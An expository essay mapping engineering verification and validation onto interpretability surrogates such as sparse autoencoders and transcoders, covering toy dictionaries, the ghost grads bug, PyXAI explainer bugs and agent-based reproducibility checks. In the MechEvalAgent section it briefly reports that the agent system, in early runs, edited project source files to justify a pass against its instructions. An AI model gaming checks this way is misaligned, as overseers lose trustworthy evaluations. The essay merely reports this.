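# Verification and validation of interpretability surrogates of neural networks

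## Verification, validation and interpretable stand-ins for neural networks

Engineers check a computer simulation, such as one of the air around a wing or the heat in a reactor, in two ways. They verify it by checking that the program solves its equations correctly, and validate it by checking how well the results represent the physical system for the intended use. A simulation can pass one check and fail the other, because a correct program can solve equations that leave out important physics, and a program with a bug can agree with an experiment by luck.

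Interpretability research, which tries to explain how neural networks work internally, has come to depend on simplified models in a similar way. The inner activity of a large language model is hard to interpret directly, so researchers train a simpler network, the surrogate, to stand in for part of the original network, and base their explanations on it. Ladner and Althoff (2026) point out in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* that familiar claims, such as that a neuron "fires for the Golden Gate Bridge", are often about the surrogate. Whether a finding about the surrogate also holds for the original network depends on how correctly researchers built the surrogate and how well it represents the original network. It is easy to mistake evidence about one of these for evidence about the other.

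### The two questions in engineering

The short definitions of verification and validation came to fluid dynamics from software engineering. In *Verification of Codes and Calculations*, Roache (1998) follows Boehm and Blottner in defining verification as "solving the equations right" and validation as "solving the right equations". Roache calls the original choice of which word got which meaning arbitrary, and keeps to it only because usage had settled.

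One of Roache's examples is a program that assumes incompressible flow, in which the fluid's density stays constant. If somebody uses it to model a vehicle re-entering the atmosphere at Mach 20, the results will disagree with experiment because the user picked the wrong equations, even though the program may contain no errors. Roache concludes that one can validate a calculation, or a range of calculations, made with a code, but not the code itself. He complains that this point "requires continual reiteration".

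*Verification, Validation, and Predictive Capability in Computational Engineering and Physics* (Oberkampf, Trucano and Hirsch, 2003) uses fuller definitions, which the US Department of Defense published in 1994 and the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics later amended. Verification means checking that the implementation matches the developer's description of the model. The amendment extends verification to the model's solution, since a correct program can still return an inaccurate answer. Validation means determining how accurately the model represents the real world "from the perspective of the intended uses of the model".

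Verification therefore has two parts, which the National Research Council's *Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* (2012) calls code verification and solution verification. Code verification checks that the program implements the intended algorithm. The natural test is a problem with an exact solution, and where none exists, engineers construct one. They pick a function, substitute it into the equations, and work out which extra source terms would make that function the exact solution. Then they run the code with those terms and check whether it reproduces the function. Solution verification estimates the error in a particular run on a real problem, where no exact solution is available, usually by recomputing on finer grids. Rider (2014), in slides from Sandia National Laboratories, prefers to call this "numerical error estimation". It is still necessary after code verification because,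 as Roache notes, passing those tests gives no estimate of accuracy on a new problem.

Verification also depends on the intended use. The National Research Council finds solution verification useful only for specified quantities of interest, because the same run can give an accurate average pressure and a very inaccurate local derivative.

Engineers disagree about whether validation includes judging whether a model is good enough. Oberkampf and colleagues use the word only for measuring the agreement between computation and experiment, and they report that the defence community also includes the judgement that the agreement is good enough. Separating the measurement from the judgement is useful even where one word covers both. For example, a surrogate might reproduce 90% of the variance in some activations, which is a measurement. Whether 90% is enough depends on what happens if the surrogate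 is wrong, and the engineering standard ASME V&V 40 starts from those consequences.

Two further rules from this literature matter for neural networks. First, verification should precede validation because, as Oberkampf and colleagues warn, several errors can cancel and make a bad model look validated. Second, as Rider notes, calibration, or adjusting parameters until the model fits the data, does not count as validation. This rule is awkward for neural network interpretability because its surrogates consist almost entirely of fitted parameters.

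### Sparse autoencoders, transcoders and replacement models

A language model splits text into tokens and keeps a vector, called the activation vector, for each one. Each layer adds its output to this running vector, which is also called the residual stream. Attention sublayers move information between tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then transforms each token's vector separately. Individual MLP neurons are mostly poor units of explanation because each tends to respond to several unrelated things.

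A popular account of this is superposition: the network represents more features than it has dimensions. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, write the assumption as

$$h=\sum_{i=1}^{d} f_i\,w_i,\qquad h\in\mathbb{R}^m,\quad m<d .$$

Here $h$ is the activation vector, $w_i$ the direction of feature $i$, and $f_i$ the strength of that feature on the current input. When there are more directions than dimensions, some must overlap, so reading a feature along its direction also picks up features whose directions overlap with it. This method still works if the features are sparse, meaning that nearly all the $f_i$ are zero on any one input.

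The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to recover the $f_i$ and $w_i$ from recorded activations alone. It has an encoder, which turns the activation vector into a much longer and mostly empty list of numbers $z$, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activation vector from that list:

$$z=\phi(W_{\text{enc}}h+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat h=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b_{\text{dec}} .$$

Each entry of $z$ is a latent, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is its direction. The whole set of directions is the dictionary. The function $\phi$ sets most entries to zero. In the commonest early version it is a ReLU, which clips negative values to zero, and training minimises the loss that Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, write as

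$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert h-\hat h\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert z\rVert_1\big].$$

The first term penalizes reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, penalizes total latent activation, and $\lambda$ sets its weight relative to the first. TopK autoencoders drop the L1 penalty and keep only the $k$ largest latents, often with an auxiliary loss to revive latents that never fire. JumpReLU autoencoders set latent activations below a threshold to zero. After training, a person or, now usually, another language model labels a latent by examining the inputs on which it fires.

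A transcoder has the same two-layer form as an SAE, but it is trained to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input. The first term of the loss therefore becomes the squared error against $\text{MLP}(h')$, where $h'$ is the vector that enters the MLP. A transcoder is a more ambitious surrogate than an SAE because it describes a step of computation rather than what is represented at one place in the network.

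Researchers can build a replacement model by swapping the original network's MLPs for transcoders, then trace causes through its latents instead of through tangled neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), following earlier work by Ameisen and colleagues, describes the goal as a model that matches the original's predictions but is much sparser.

Engineers already use the word "surrogate" in a different sense. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (Palar, Saves and colleagues, 2026) reserves it for a fast emulator of a computationally demanding simulation, and explicitly distinguishes this from the simplified, readable proxy of explainable machine learning. Such an emulator is meant to save computing time and may be quite opaque, whereas a sparse autoencoder (SAE) saves no computing time and is meant only to be readable by people.

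### Why validation needs a stated use

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis, without a correction for multiple comparisons, found brain regions that predicted social emotions. The paper collects similar false findings from research on neural networks and proposes defining an explanation as a surrogate model that somebody fits to answer certain questions about a computational system.

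Three choices fix the task. The first is a set of queries with a distribution $\mu$ over them, for instance "what would the network output if we forced this activation to zero?" The second is the class $\mathcal{E}$ of admissible surrogates, such as all SAEs of a given size. The third is a measure of discrepancy $D$ between the network's true answer and the surrogate's answer. A surrogate $e$ then has the risk

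$$L_\mu(e)=\mathbb{E}_{q\sim\mu}\big[D\big(q(\mathfrak{C}),\,S_e(q)\big)\big],$$

where $\mathfrak{C}$ is the network together with the inputs under study, $q(\mathfrak{C})$ is the true answer to query $q$, and $S_e(q)$ is the surrogate's. Without $\mu$ and $D$ there is no number to compute. "Is this SAE valid?" is an unfinished question in exactly the sense in which "is this flow code valid?" was for Roache.

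The choice of metric changes how surrogates rank in practice. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* scored two sparse replacements for an MLP: a transcoder, and a small selection of the MLP's own neurons whose output passes through a trained linear map. On Gemma 3 4B, an open-weights Google model, the neurons gave lower KL divergence, meaning that the replacement model's next-token predictions stayed closer to the original's. The transcoder left much less of the variance in the MLP's output unexplained. The better surrogate therefore depends on whether the user wants to reproduce predictions or activations. The paper infers that some of what transcoders capture is irrelevant to the model's behaviour. That seems right for the test text, but structure that had no effect there could still matter on other inputs or under interventions.

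*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* acknowledges that researchers can choose a task that favours their preferred surrogate, and asks only that they make the choice public. It calls the most common error a mismatch between estimand and claim, in which researchers measure one quantity and report another. For example, they find that a concept is readable from the activations and claim that the network computes with it. Exploratory work, which aims to produce hypotheses, falls outside the framework, and it would be unreasonable to require a validated surrogate at that stage.

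### The engineering chain, carried over

Searches up to October 2026 found no work that explicitly applies the term "verification and validation" to SAEs or transcoders. The mapping below is therefore a new proposal without published support.

The nearest precedent is *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning* (Jakeman, Barba and colleagues, 2025), which makes 16 recommendations for scientific machine learning, the use of learned models to predict physical systems. It keeps the engineering distinction between verification and validation and reports where that distinction is hard to apply. There is often no theory to predict how fast a learned model's error should shrink, and there is no general recipe for refining the model as one refines a grid. The error may also level off simply because the optimiser is stuck. Its recommendations include varying the training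 data and the random seed and reporting the spread, and testing the code on data from a model with known parameters. Its running example is an ice-sheet model of the Humboldt Glacier in Greenland, which is judged by whether its predicted outputs are right. Sparse autoencoders differ because their users want the latents, and the output is only a means of training them.

Oberkampf and colleagues reproduce a 1979 diagram with three elements: reality, the conceptual model (the equations and their assumptions), and the computerised model. Verification links the conceptual model to the computerised model, and validation links the computerised model back to reality. Qualification links reality to the conceptual model and covers whether the chosen equations are suitable. For interpretability, it helps to divide this chain into more steps.

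| Engineering simulation | Interpretability surrogate | Error that can enter here | Check that bears on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | The original network on a stated range of inputs | The range omits inputs that matter for the use | A written intended use |
| Conceptual model | The hypothesis that activations are sparse sums of feature directions | The network represents some things in another form | The error that remains under the best dictionary of this kind |
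| Equations | The surrogate's architecture and training loss | The loss rewards dictionaries that miss the features | Theory, and synthetic data with planted features |
| Code | The training and evaluation code | Bugs, or activations from the wrong layer | Code review and reruns |
| Computed solution | The trained dictionary | Training ends at a poor or arbitrary solution | Repeated training with other seeds and data |

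Validation closes the loop. It compares the trained dictionary with the original network on the questions for which people will use it.

The planted-feature test in the third row resembles the method of manufactured solutions. The tester chooses the features, generates activations from them, trains an SAE on those activations, and checks whether it recovers the features. In engineering, a failure suggests an error in the code, because theory guarantees that correct code would converge to the chosen function. An SAE may fail because of its code, its optimiser or its loss, and the test alone does not show which is at fault.

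Reconstruction error also belongs at two places on the chain. It is part of the training objective, so its value during training indicates how well the optimisation went, which is a matter of solution verification. On fresh inputs, it also compares the surrogate's output with real activations from the original network. This is validation evidence, but only for using the surrogate to reproduce activations on that kind of text. It does not by itself show whether the latents are the network's features.

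### A separate gap between hypothesis and loss

In a flow simulation, the equations are most or all of the conceptual model. A modeller who believes that mass is conserved writes that down as an equation. The hypothesis behind an SAE is about how the network stores information, and the SAE's loss does not state it directly. The loss rewards good reconstruction from few or small latents, in the hope that the dictionary with the lowest loss will be the true one.

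Tang and colleagues examined that hope under the favourable assumption that activations are sparse, non-negative sums of fixed directions, and asked which dictionaries then minimise the reconstruction error. A dictionary of true features achieves a low error, within a bound that grows with the overlap between directions. But when the surrogate has more latents than there are features, many other solutions also meet the conditions for zero error, and some of these recover no true feature. They also showed such a case on synthetic data. The theorem concerns an approximate loss that counts only inputs with a single active feature, and it leaves out bias terms and the L1 penalty, so it does not apply directly to every SAE in use.

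A small example shows that the L1 penalty can favour the wrong dictionary when features often occur together. Two true features lie in a plane, one along each axis, each with strength 0 or 1. A rotated dictionary has three latents, one along the diagonal $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ and two along $\pm(1,-1)/\sqrt2$, with a ReLU encoder that uses the same directions. It reconstructs every input exactly, although none of its latents points along a true feature. On an input with one feature, the true dictionary has a total activation of 1 and the rotated one about 1.41. On an input with both, the totals are 2 and about 1.41. The L1 penalty therefore favours the true dictionary when the features mostly occur alone, and the rotated one when more than about 41% of the non-empty inputs contain both. The hypothesis does not specify how often features occur together, and above that threshold even perfect code and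 a perfect optimiser would rank the wrong dictionary first.

Bad optimisation is a different fault. Tang and colleagues give an example, again with two features and two latents, in which only one latent may fire at a time. One latent fires for both features and reconstructs their average, the other never fires, and the loss is 1 when it could be 0. Training can get stuck there because changing only the encoder or only the decoder does not reduce the loss. A better run would fix this, but no amount of training fixes the rotated dictionary. If a latent responds to two unrelated things, a researcher cannot tell from that alone which fault is present. Tang and colleagues propose tying some latents to known directions, which helps with the rotated dictionary but requires knowing a few of the features beforehand.

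### Where the analogy bends

The best-known attack on the terms "verification" and "validation" came from the earth sciences. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences*, argued that nobody can verify or validate a model of a natural system. Such systems are open, meaning that their models need inputs that are not fully known. A groundwater model, for example, needs the porosity of rock that nobody has drilled, and measurements themselves rest on further assumptions. Different models can also produce the same output, and two wrong assumptions can cancel without anyone noticing. Anyone who concludes that a model is true because its output matches observations commits the fallacy of affirming the consequent. Observations can only confirm a model by degrees. Oreskes et al. supposed in passing that the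 same is true of many artificial intelligence models.

Roache dismissed the argument as "worthless semantics and effete philosophizing" from people with no feel for error tolerance or range of applicability. He has a point about the terminology, since an engineer who validates a calculation to within 5% claims no final truth. His reply is less effective against the problem that several models can fit equally well.

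The part of the objection about access is much weaker for a neural network, because the weights are stored exactly. Anyone who has them can run the original network on any input, overwrite any activation and record the effects, then repeat the experiment later with the same result. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* counts this as an advantage over other sciences. The part about openness still applies to the inputs, since nobody can test every text and users may supply texts unlike those tested.

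Non-uniqueness survives intact. The rotated dictionary above is an instance of it, and more data of the same kind would not expose it.

Neural networks also pose a new difficulty, because no instrument can measure a trained network's true features. Groundwater modellers, by contrast, can drill a well and measure the water level without consulting their model. Shi and colleagues stress that a network's true features are usually unknown, and that researchers estimate them with the very methods under test. They grade claims about a feature on six levels, from its presence in the activations to an explanation of the network's computation, and they note that a latent with a good verbal description may correspond to nothing the network uses.

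One exception is a network built so that the correct dictionary is known. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a model whose MLP output is, by construction, a sum of a few known vectors, so a dictionary can be compared with them. In this model, the average cosine similarity to the true vectors was 52.6% higher for the transcoder's directions than for the SAE's. It is an open question how far this result carries over to ordinary networks, which are not designed to be sparse.

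How much it matters that the true features are unknown depends on the claim. Researchers can test a replacement model's prediction of an intervention's effect without knowing the true features, by making the intervention in the original network and comparing the results. But comparing outputs cannot settle a claim to have discovered a feature.

Roache also discusses a simplified flow code that agrees with a fuller one. The agreement shows that the simplification was harmless, but neither code has been compared with an experiment, so he suggests calling this "justification" rather than "validation". Checking an SAE against a language model seems similar, since it also compares one model with a fuller one. But this comparison counts as validation if the question is about the language model itself, because the language model is then the reality, though not if the question is about the world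 that the language model describes.

### Formal verification

Computer scientists use "verification" in yet another sense, for a mathematical proof that a system has some property on every input in a given set. Ladner and Althoff apply such proofs to surrogates. They call an SAE δ-equivalent to the original network on a set of activation vectors if every coordinate of its reconstruction is within δ of the original value for every vector in the set. For a transcoder, they compare its output with the MLP's output. The set covers the activations that arise when synonyms replace words in a sentence, and all points between them. A proof program gives an upper bound on the worst error, and a search for inputs with large errors gives a lower bound.

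In engineering terms, this proof is validation because it bounds the distance between the surrogate and the original network over a stated range of inputs. It would be equally informative if the training code had many bugs. For GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, Ladner and Althoff could certify a δ below 1 for the sparse autoencoder (SAE) at layer 1, but both bounds grew in later layers. Retraining the layer-6 SAE to take the proof into account reduced its certified bound by about 90%. The method cannot yet follow inputs through a whole model, so they built the input set separately at each layer.

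A proof over a continuous set establishes more than any number of test sentences can, and it partly answers the objection that tests only ever confirm. But it does not help us choose among dictionaries. The rotated dictionary in the plane, for example, reconstructs every input perfectly, so it would qualify for a certificate with δ = 0.

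## Checking the code by review and rerunning

Every number reported about a surrogate comes from a program, including certified error bounds like Ladner and Althoff's. Engineers verify code by running it on problems with known exact solutions. Nobody knows the exact solution for a dictionary trained on a real network, but a tester can work out in advance what much of the surrounding code should output.

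### Tests with a known answer

The simplest test involves no training, so the optimiser cannot cause a failure. The tester sets the surrogate's weights by hand, feeds in a planted input, and compares the program's loss with one worked out on paper. For example, if two features lie along the axes of a plane and the dictionary contains only the first, the reconstruction of the input $(1,1)$ is $(1,0)$. The squared error and the total activation are both 1, so the loss must be $1+\lambda$. A program that averages the squared error over the two coordinates, instead of summing it as the formula does, returns $0.5+\lambda$. In a network with thousands of coordinates, the same mistake makes the sparsity penalty thousands of times stronger relative to the reconstruction error.

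Training also depends on the gradient, which gives the slope of the loss with respect to each weight. A gradient check nudges one weight $\theta$ up and down by a small $\varepsilon$ and compares

$$\frac{\mathcal{L}(\theta+\varepsilon)-\mathcal{L}(\theta-\varepsilon)}{2\varepsilon}$$

with the slope that the program computed. Software libraries derive most gradients automatically, so the check matters mainly where a method alters them on purpose.

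Mistakes in the data are harder to notice. If a script reads layer 7 and labels it layer 6, the SAE trains normally and its loss looks ordinary. A tester can catch this by writing the stored vectors back into the network at the labeled layer and running the rest of the network. The output should match the untouched run, whereas vectors from another layer will usually change it. The same check works for evaluation code. Researchers often measure how much a language model's loss rises when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activations. If they put the real activations back instead, the loss should not rise.

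Scaling needs a separate check. The April 2024 issue of *Circuits Updates*, informal notes from the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic, describes a training recipe that multiplies all activations by one constant so that their average length is $\sqrt n$, where $n$ is their dimension. This gives $\lambda$ the same meaning for networks of different sizes. A tester can measure the average length, which should be 64 for $n=4096$. After training, Anthropic rescales each decoder column to length 1 and multiplies the matching encoder weights and bias by the old length. Reconstructions must be identical before and after this rescaling, so comparing them on a few vectors will show whether the code left the bias unscaled.

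Independent reimplementation is slower but covers more, since a second team working from the published description is unlikely to repeat the first team's bugs. Anthropic reimplemented two newer designs, Gated and TopK SAEs, and confirmed that both clearly improved on SAEs with an L1 penalty. Disagreement between two teams is harder to interpret, because either program may have a bug, the settings may differ, or the description may be wrong. The January 2025 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) has a correction notice for a writing error in an earlier version of its training recipe. Such an error can lead a reviewer to report a bug in correct code.

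### Bugs in the libraries underneath

SAE code usually depends on general-purpose libraries for running language models. *The Foundation Cracks* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined 313 bug fixes from 2024 in two of these libraries, Hugging Face Transformers and vLLM. About half of the bugs caused crashes, which are obvious. In 37% of the Transformers cases and 43% of the vLLM cases, the program ran to the end but did the wrong thing. The paper also mentions faulty code for gradient accumulation (adding up gradients over several small batches) that had silently harmed training in several libraries for years.

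Jiang and colleagues then ran the libraries' own test suites, which contain 7,748 test functions but missed most of the bugs. They attributed 42% of the misses to inadequate test cases, 32% to missing test code and 26% to weak criteria for a correct result. This finding partly reflects the sample, because bugs that the tests catch before release need no later fix and so would not be included. Even so, these widely used libraries have dedicated maintainers, and code written for a single interpretability paper probably has far fewer tests.

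About 40% of the tests compare the output with a handwritten answer, but nobody can write down the correct dictionary for a real language model. Tests that require two runs to agree, such as the one for rescaled decoder columns, are useful because they don't need a known answer.

### The ghost grads bug

SAE developers mostly judge a change to their code by the training loss. In 2024 Anthropic found a bug that developers would have kept if they had judged the fix this way.

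The bug was in a remedy for dead latents, which never fire and so waste capacity. A ReLU passes no gradient to a latent that is off, so a dead latent has little chance of recovering through ordinary training. Anthropic had first used resampling, which gives dead latents new starting weights. In January 2024 Anthropic proposed ghost grads, an extra loss term computed in five steps:

1. Compute the reconstruction as usual, and the residual $r=h-\hat h$ that it leaves unexplained.
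2. Run the autoencoder again with only the dead latents, meaning those that have not fired for 2 million tokens, and replace the ReLU with an exponential.
3. Rescale the resulting vector to half the length of $r$.
4. Compute the squared error between this vector and $r$.
5. Rescale that error to equal the ordinary reconstruction error, and add it to the loss.

The exponential is always positive and rising, so the dead latents receive a gradient that pushes them to explain what the live ones miss. The program treats the scale factors in steps 3 and 5 as constants when it computes this gradient. A gradient check has to hold them constant too, or correct code will fail it. Step 5 also makes the extra term equal the reconstruction error whatever the dead latents do, so the term's value doesn't show whether the code that computes it works.

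In February Anthropic reported that its implementation had marked every latent as dead for the first K steps of training, and had therefore applied ghost grads to the whole dictionary. When the team removed the bug, the training loss got worse. This loss included only the reconstruction error and the L1 penalty, not the ghost term, so the bug had improved the quantity that training was meant to lower. Anthropic gave neither K nor the size of the difference, and said that it did not understand well why or when ghost grads helped. One guess is that the bug pushed latents towards unexplained parts of the activations before they could die.

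A good loss therefore does not show that the code matches its description. A developer who looked only at the loss would have kept the bug and rejected the fix. Developers could plausibly work this way, since Anthropic wrote in April that it was generally excited by a change that consistently lowered the loss by at least 1%. It would have been easy to test the code directly by checking that the list of dead latents is empty until the program has processed 2 million tokens, because no latent can have been silent for that long before then.

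Google DeepMind's interpretability team wrote its own version of ghost grads and found that it did worse than resampling. Its version became competitive only after the team multiplied the extra term by the share of latents that were dead. The bug may explain the disagreement, since Anthropic's favourable January results presumably came from the faulty code. But the teams also used different models and training code, which could explain it too.

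In March Anthropic reported that, after bug fixes and other changes to its training code, several earlier improvements no longer made a meaningful difference. It added notices to the January and February posts that its views on ghost grads had changed. By April it used neither ghost grads nor resampling, because fewer than 1% of latents were dead at the end of training and it had seen no improvement in loss from either method. The benefit reported in January seems to have depended on the rest of the code at the time.

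### A guaranteed method with faulty code

A mathematical guarantee does not remove the need to test the code. The clearest example from outside neural networks is PyXAI, a software library that explains the predictions of models built from decision trees, such as random forests. In *PyXAI*, Audemard, Lagniez and colleagues describe the library's explanations as faithful because it derives them from the model itself.

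One kind of explanation answers "why this prediction?" with a set of input features that is enough to fix the prediction. Suppose the classifier $\kappa$ assigns the input $v$ to class $c$. By the definition in *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023), a set $X$ of features is sufficient if

$$\forall x:\ \Big[\bigwedge_{i\in X}(x_i=v_i)\Big]\rightarrow \kappa(x)=c .$$

In words, every input that agrees with $v$ on the features in $X$ gets the same class as $v$. An abductive explanation is a sufficient set that is no longer sufficient if any feature is removed.

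This definition makes errors easy to find. The tester searches for an input that agrees with $v$ on every feature in $X$ but gets a different class. A logic solver can do this search, and anyone can confirm a counterexample by running the classifier on it. To check for unnecessary features, the tester drops each feature in $X$ in turn and checks whether the rest still suffice.

In *Uncovering Bugs in Formal Explainers*, Huang, Izza and colleagues (2025) checked PyXAI's output against definitions of this kind and found incorrect explanations on most of the datasets they analysed. They counted insufficient sets separately from sets that were sufficient but too large. Marques-Silva, one of the paper's four authors, later wrote in *Trustable Explainable AI* (2026) that formal guarantees "only matter if the implemented explainers can be validated for bugs", which engineers would call verification.

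PyXAI's developers responded in *About the paper "Uncovering Bugs in Formal Explainers"*, where they acknowledged one bug. A random forest classifies by a vote of its trees, and PyXAI had mishandled ties, which produced some wrong explanations. The developers fixed the bug and said such cases looked infrequent and would probably be rarer in forests with more trees.

PyXAI's developers disputed most of the other findings because the study had used definitions that PyXAI does not. PyXAI builds its explanations from the conditions inside the trees, such as "A > 5", rather than from the exact values of features. In the developers' example, a forest returns "positive" when A is above 5 and either A is at most 30 or B is false. For an input with A = 25 and B false, PyXAI's approach gives two explanations: "A is above 5 and at most 30", and "A is above 5 and B is false". Under the study's definition,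 the second is too large because the exact value A = 25 is enough to determine the prediction without B. The developers prefer conditions because one condition can cover a range of values instead of a single value.

That is a good reply about the explanations that the study counted as too large, but it does not apply to the insufficient ones. If a set of conditions guarantees the prediction, then fixing the features in those conditions at their actual values also guarantees it. So a set that fails the study's test of sufficiency also fails PyXAI's. Insufficient explanations are more serious failures than oversized ones, because an explanation with an unnecessary feature is still true.

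The developers made a different argument about contrastive explanations, which state what would have to change for the prediction to change. They reported that the study's faulty examples disappear when PyXAI is given a domain theory, a list of logical links between conditions (for instance, that A > 30 implies A > 5). Whether the testers were wrong to omit the theory or PyXAI was too easy to misuse depends on what its documentation had led users to expect. PyXAI's *Release Notes* acknowledge bugs more openly than the reply does, describing version 1.1.1 as a release that "addresses bugs in formal explainers, as documented in the paper".

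The same two problems can arise with surrogates. A certified bound on an SAE's error holds only if the certifying program implements the proof correctly. The tester and the developer also need to agree on the specification before a mismatch counts as a bug. For example, Anthropic's posts used a threshold of 2 million tokens for "dead" in January 2024 and 10 million samples in April.

### Rerunning whole research projects

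Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, checked how often the code behind interpretability research runs and reproduces the reported results. They built MechEvalAgent, a group of AI agents that rerun a project's experiments and inspect its plan, code and report. One agent repeats the work without seeing the report, so it cannot copy the conclusions, and another compares its results with the original ones.

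They applied it to 30 projects. AI agents had produced 20 of them, ten replicating known results and ten investigating open questions such as how a model represents sarcasm. The other ten were repositories published by human researchers. None of the 30 task descriptions mentions an SAE or a transcoder, so the results are only indirect evidence about surrogate code.

Over 90% of the projects had at least one reproducibility failure, and 80% had at least one coherence failure. In one replication, the research agent reported a score of 0.66 for its circuit, the parts of the network it considered responsible for a behaviour. The rerun gave 0.72, because the original code had silently used only the first 20 examples. In another, the agent concluded that its evidence "strongly supports" the hypothesis, although its circuit retained −4.2% of the model's performance. One human-written repository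 lacked the code for two of its paper's experiments, and another contained a notebook that would not open.

The 90% figure sounds worse than it is because the criteria were strict. Bai and colleagues ran the evaluation three times and counted an item as passed only if it passed every time. A project counted toward the 90% if it failed any one of up to eleven items. One of these items is redundant code, such as a block that was copied instead of made into a function, which is untidy but does not make a result wrong. MechEvalAgent and the human judges agreed on this item only 30–40% of the time. Pass rates for individual items averaged 79% for the human repositories and about 75% for the agents' projects. Pass rates rose when items were decided by a majority vote over the three runs, though failures in the code remained among the most common.

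Bai and colleagues also compared MechEvalAgent with human judges who used the same checklists. The humans found 87 issues. MechEvalAgent caught 67 of these and reported 51 more. The judges were three of the paper's authors, with one judge per project, so the study does not measure how often two humans would have agreed. The same judges rated the quality of MechEvalAgent's findings above 4.7 out of 5, but they were rating their own system, so someone outside the team needs to check whether the 51 extra issues are real. Some are easy to confirm from the files, such as the shortcut with 20 examples, which the human judge had missed.

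MechEvalAgent's agreement with the judges was above 80% when it could run the code, but fell to about 45% on average when it could read only the report, or could read the code but not run it. The drop was partly because the restricted versions tended to mark as failed anything they could not check. In early runs, the full system sometimes edited a project's source files to justify a pass, although its instructions forbade this.

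MechEvalAgent's three groups of checks do not line up neatly with verification and validation:

| Group | Check | Question it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | The code follows the plan | Code verification |
| Coherence | The conclusions match the results, with adequate effect sizes and error bars | Neither directly; it tests the step from result to claim |
| Reproducibility | The code runs and computes what its description states | Code verification |
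| Reproducibility | A rerun gives results within 5% of the original | Verification, except for bugs that the rerun repeats |
| Generalizability | The finding holds on a new input | Validation, but one success is enough to pass |
| Generalizability | The finding holds in a new model | Whether the finding extends beyond the original network |

Rerunning the same code repeats any bugs in it, so an exact rerun is weaker evidence of correctness than people often assume. For example, an exact rerun would have reproduced the ghost grads bug. The rerun exposed the 20-example shortcut only because the agent followed the written instructions where the code differed from them.

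### What clean code leaves open

An SAE program that passes all of these tests computes the stated loss correctly, on activations from the stated layer, with the right gradients. Training may still have got stuck, as in Tang and colleagues' two-latent example, and a review would find no error in the code. The same program might also learn a different dictionary from another random seed.

Even when the code is correct, the loss can be a poor guide to the network's features, as the example of the rotated dictionary shows. Anthropic acknowledged in April 2024 that its work on the training recipe explicitly aimed to lower the loss and "didn't grapple with loss not being the ultimate objective we care about".

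## Checking convergence by repeated training

Engineers can usually estimate how far a correct program's answer is from the exact solution of its equations, but SAE researchers have no comparable way to tell whether training stopped too early or got stuck.

### Grid refinement

A flow simulation divides space into cells, and theory predicts how fast the error should shrink as the cells get smaller. In a second-order method, the error is proportional to the square of the grid spacing, so halving the spacing should divide the error by four. Suppose three runs, each with half the spacing of the one before, have errors of 0.16, 0.04 and 0.01. The observed order of accuracy is

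$$\hat p=\frac{\ln(0.16/0.04)}{\ln 2}=2,$$

which matches the prediction. Errors of 0.16, 0.08 and 0.04 would give an order of 1, and the engineer would look for a mistake.

This calculation needs the exact answer, but Roy explains in *Verification* how to do without it. Suppose the runs return 1.16, 1.04 and 1.01, and the engineer doesn't know that the exact answer is 1.00. Successive results differ by 0.12 and 0.03, so the ratio is again four. Richardson extrapolation then estimates the exact answer as $1.01-0.03/3=1.00$, which puts the remaining error at 0.01. The estimate is reliable only if the grids are fine enough for the predicted rate to hold, which Roy calls extremely difficult to achieve in complex applications.

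On each grid, the solver usually reaches its answer by repeated correction. Engineers monitor the residual, which measures how far the current answer is from satisfying the equations. Roy warns that a small residual does not by itself show how large the error is in the quantity of interest. In his example of flow through a packed bed of spheres, the residual had to fall to about $10^{-6}$ before the pressure gradient was accurate to 0.01%. Finding this threshold required running the solver well past it once.

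### Why a flat loss curve is not enough

SAE training has no such test. The loss is non-convex, so different starting points can lead to different local minima, and, as with many learned models, no theory predicts how fast the loss should fall. Enlarging the dictionary also differs from refining a grid because it changes the problem being solved, and the best solution to the new problem may split one latent of the smaller dictionary into several.

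The training schedule alone can flatten the loss curve, so the loss can stop falling before the weights have converged, although researchers often use this as their check. Anthropic's January 2025 recipe lowers the learning rate to zero over the last 20% of training. The steps become so small that the loss barely changes, even if the weights have not converged. The recipe also raises the coefficient of the sparsity penalty from zero to its final value over the whole run, so the loss at the end is a different quantity from the loss halfway through.

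The share of dead latents is another common sign of convergence. To keep this share low, Anthropic's recipe starts with about 10,000 latents firing on each input and adds a small penalty that gives silent latents a gradient. A low share shows that the run is using its capacity, but the live latents may still be changing direction.

This recipe draws each starting decoder weight at random from between $-1/\sqrt n$ and $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the dimension of the activations. An earlier version of the page, since corrected, gave the limits as $\pm1/n$, which makes the starting weights 64 times too small for $n=4096$. In an ordinary SAE, the encoder starts as a scaled copy of the decoder, so its weights would be too small as well. Repeating the run with other random seeds would not expose the mistake, because every seed would draw from the same wrong range. Anthropic did not estimate the mistake's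 effect, and said that it had not extensively tested all of the recipe's choices.

### How researchers match latents

A different random seed gives an SAE different starting weights. If training has found the solution that the loss defines, and there is only one, then runs with different seeds should end with the same dictionary. Each run lists its latents in an arbitrary order, so researchers must first pair them up. They usually measure similarity by the cosine between two latents' directions,

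$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert},$$

which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They then either pair each latent with its nearest neighbour in the other dictionary, or use the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity.

A common threshold for a match is a cosine of 0.7, an angle of about 46 degrees. This is fairly lenient, because an equal mixture of two perpendicular features has a cosine of 0.707 with each and so counts as a match for either one. In the earlier example of a rotated dictionary in the plane, both true features would match diagonal latents, even though the dictionary contains neither feature.

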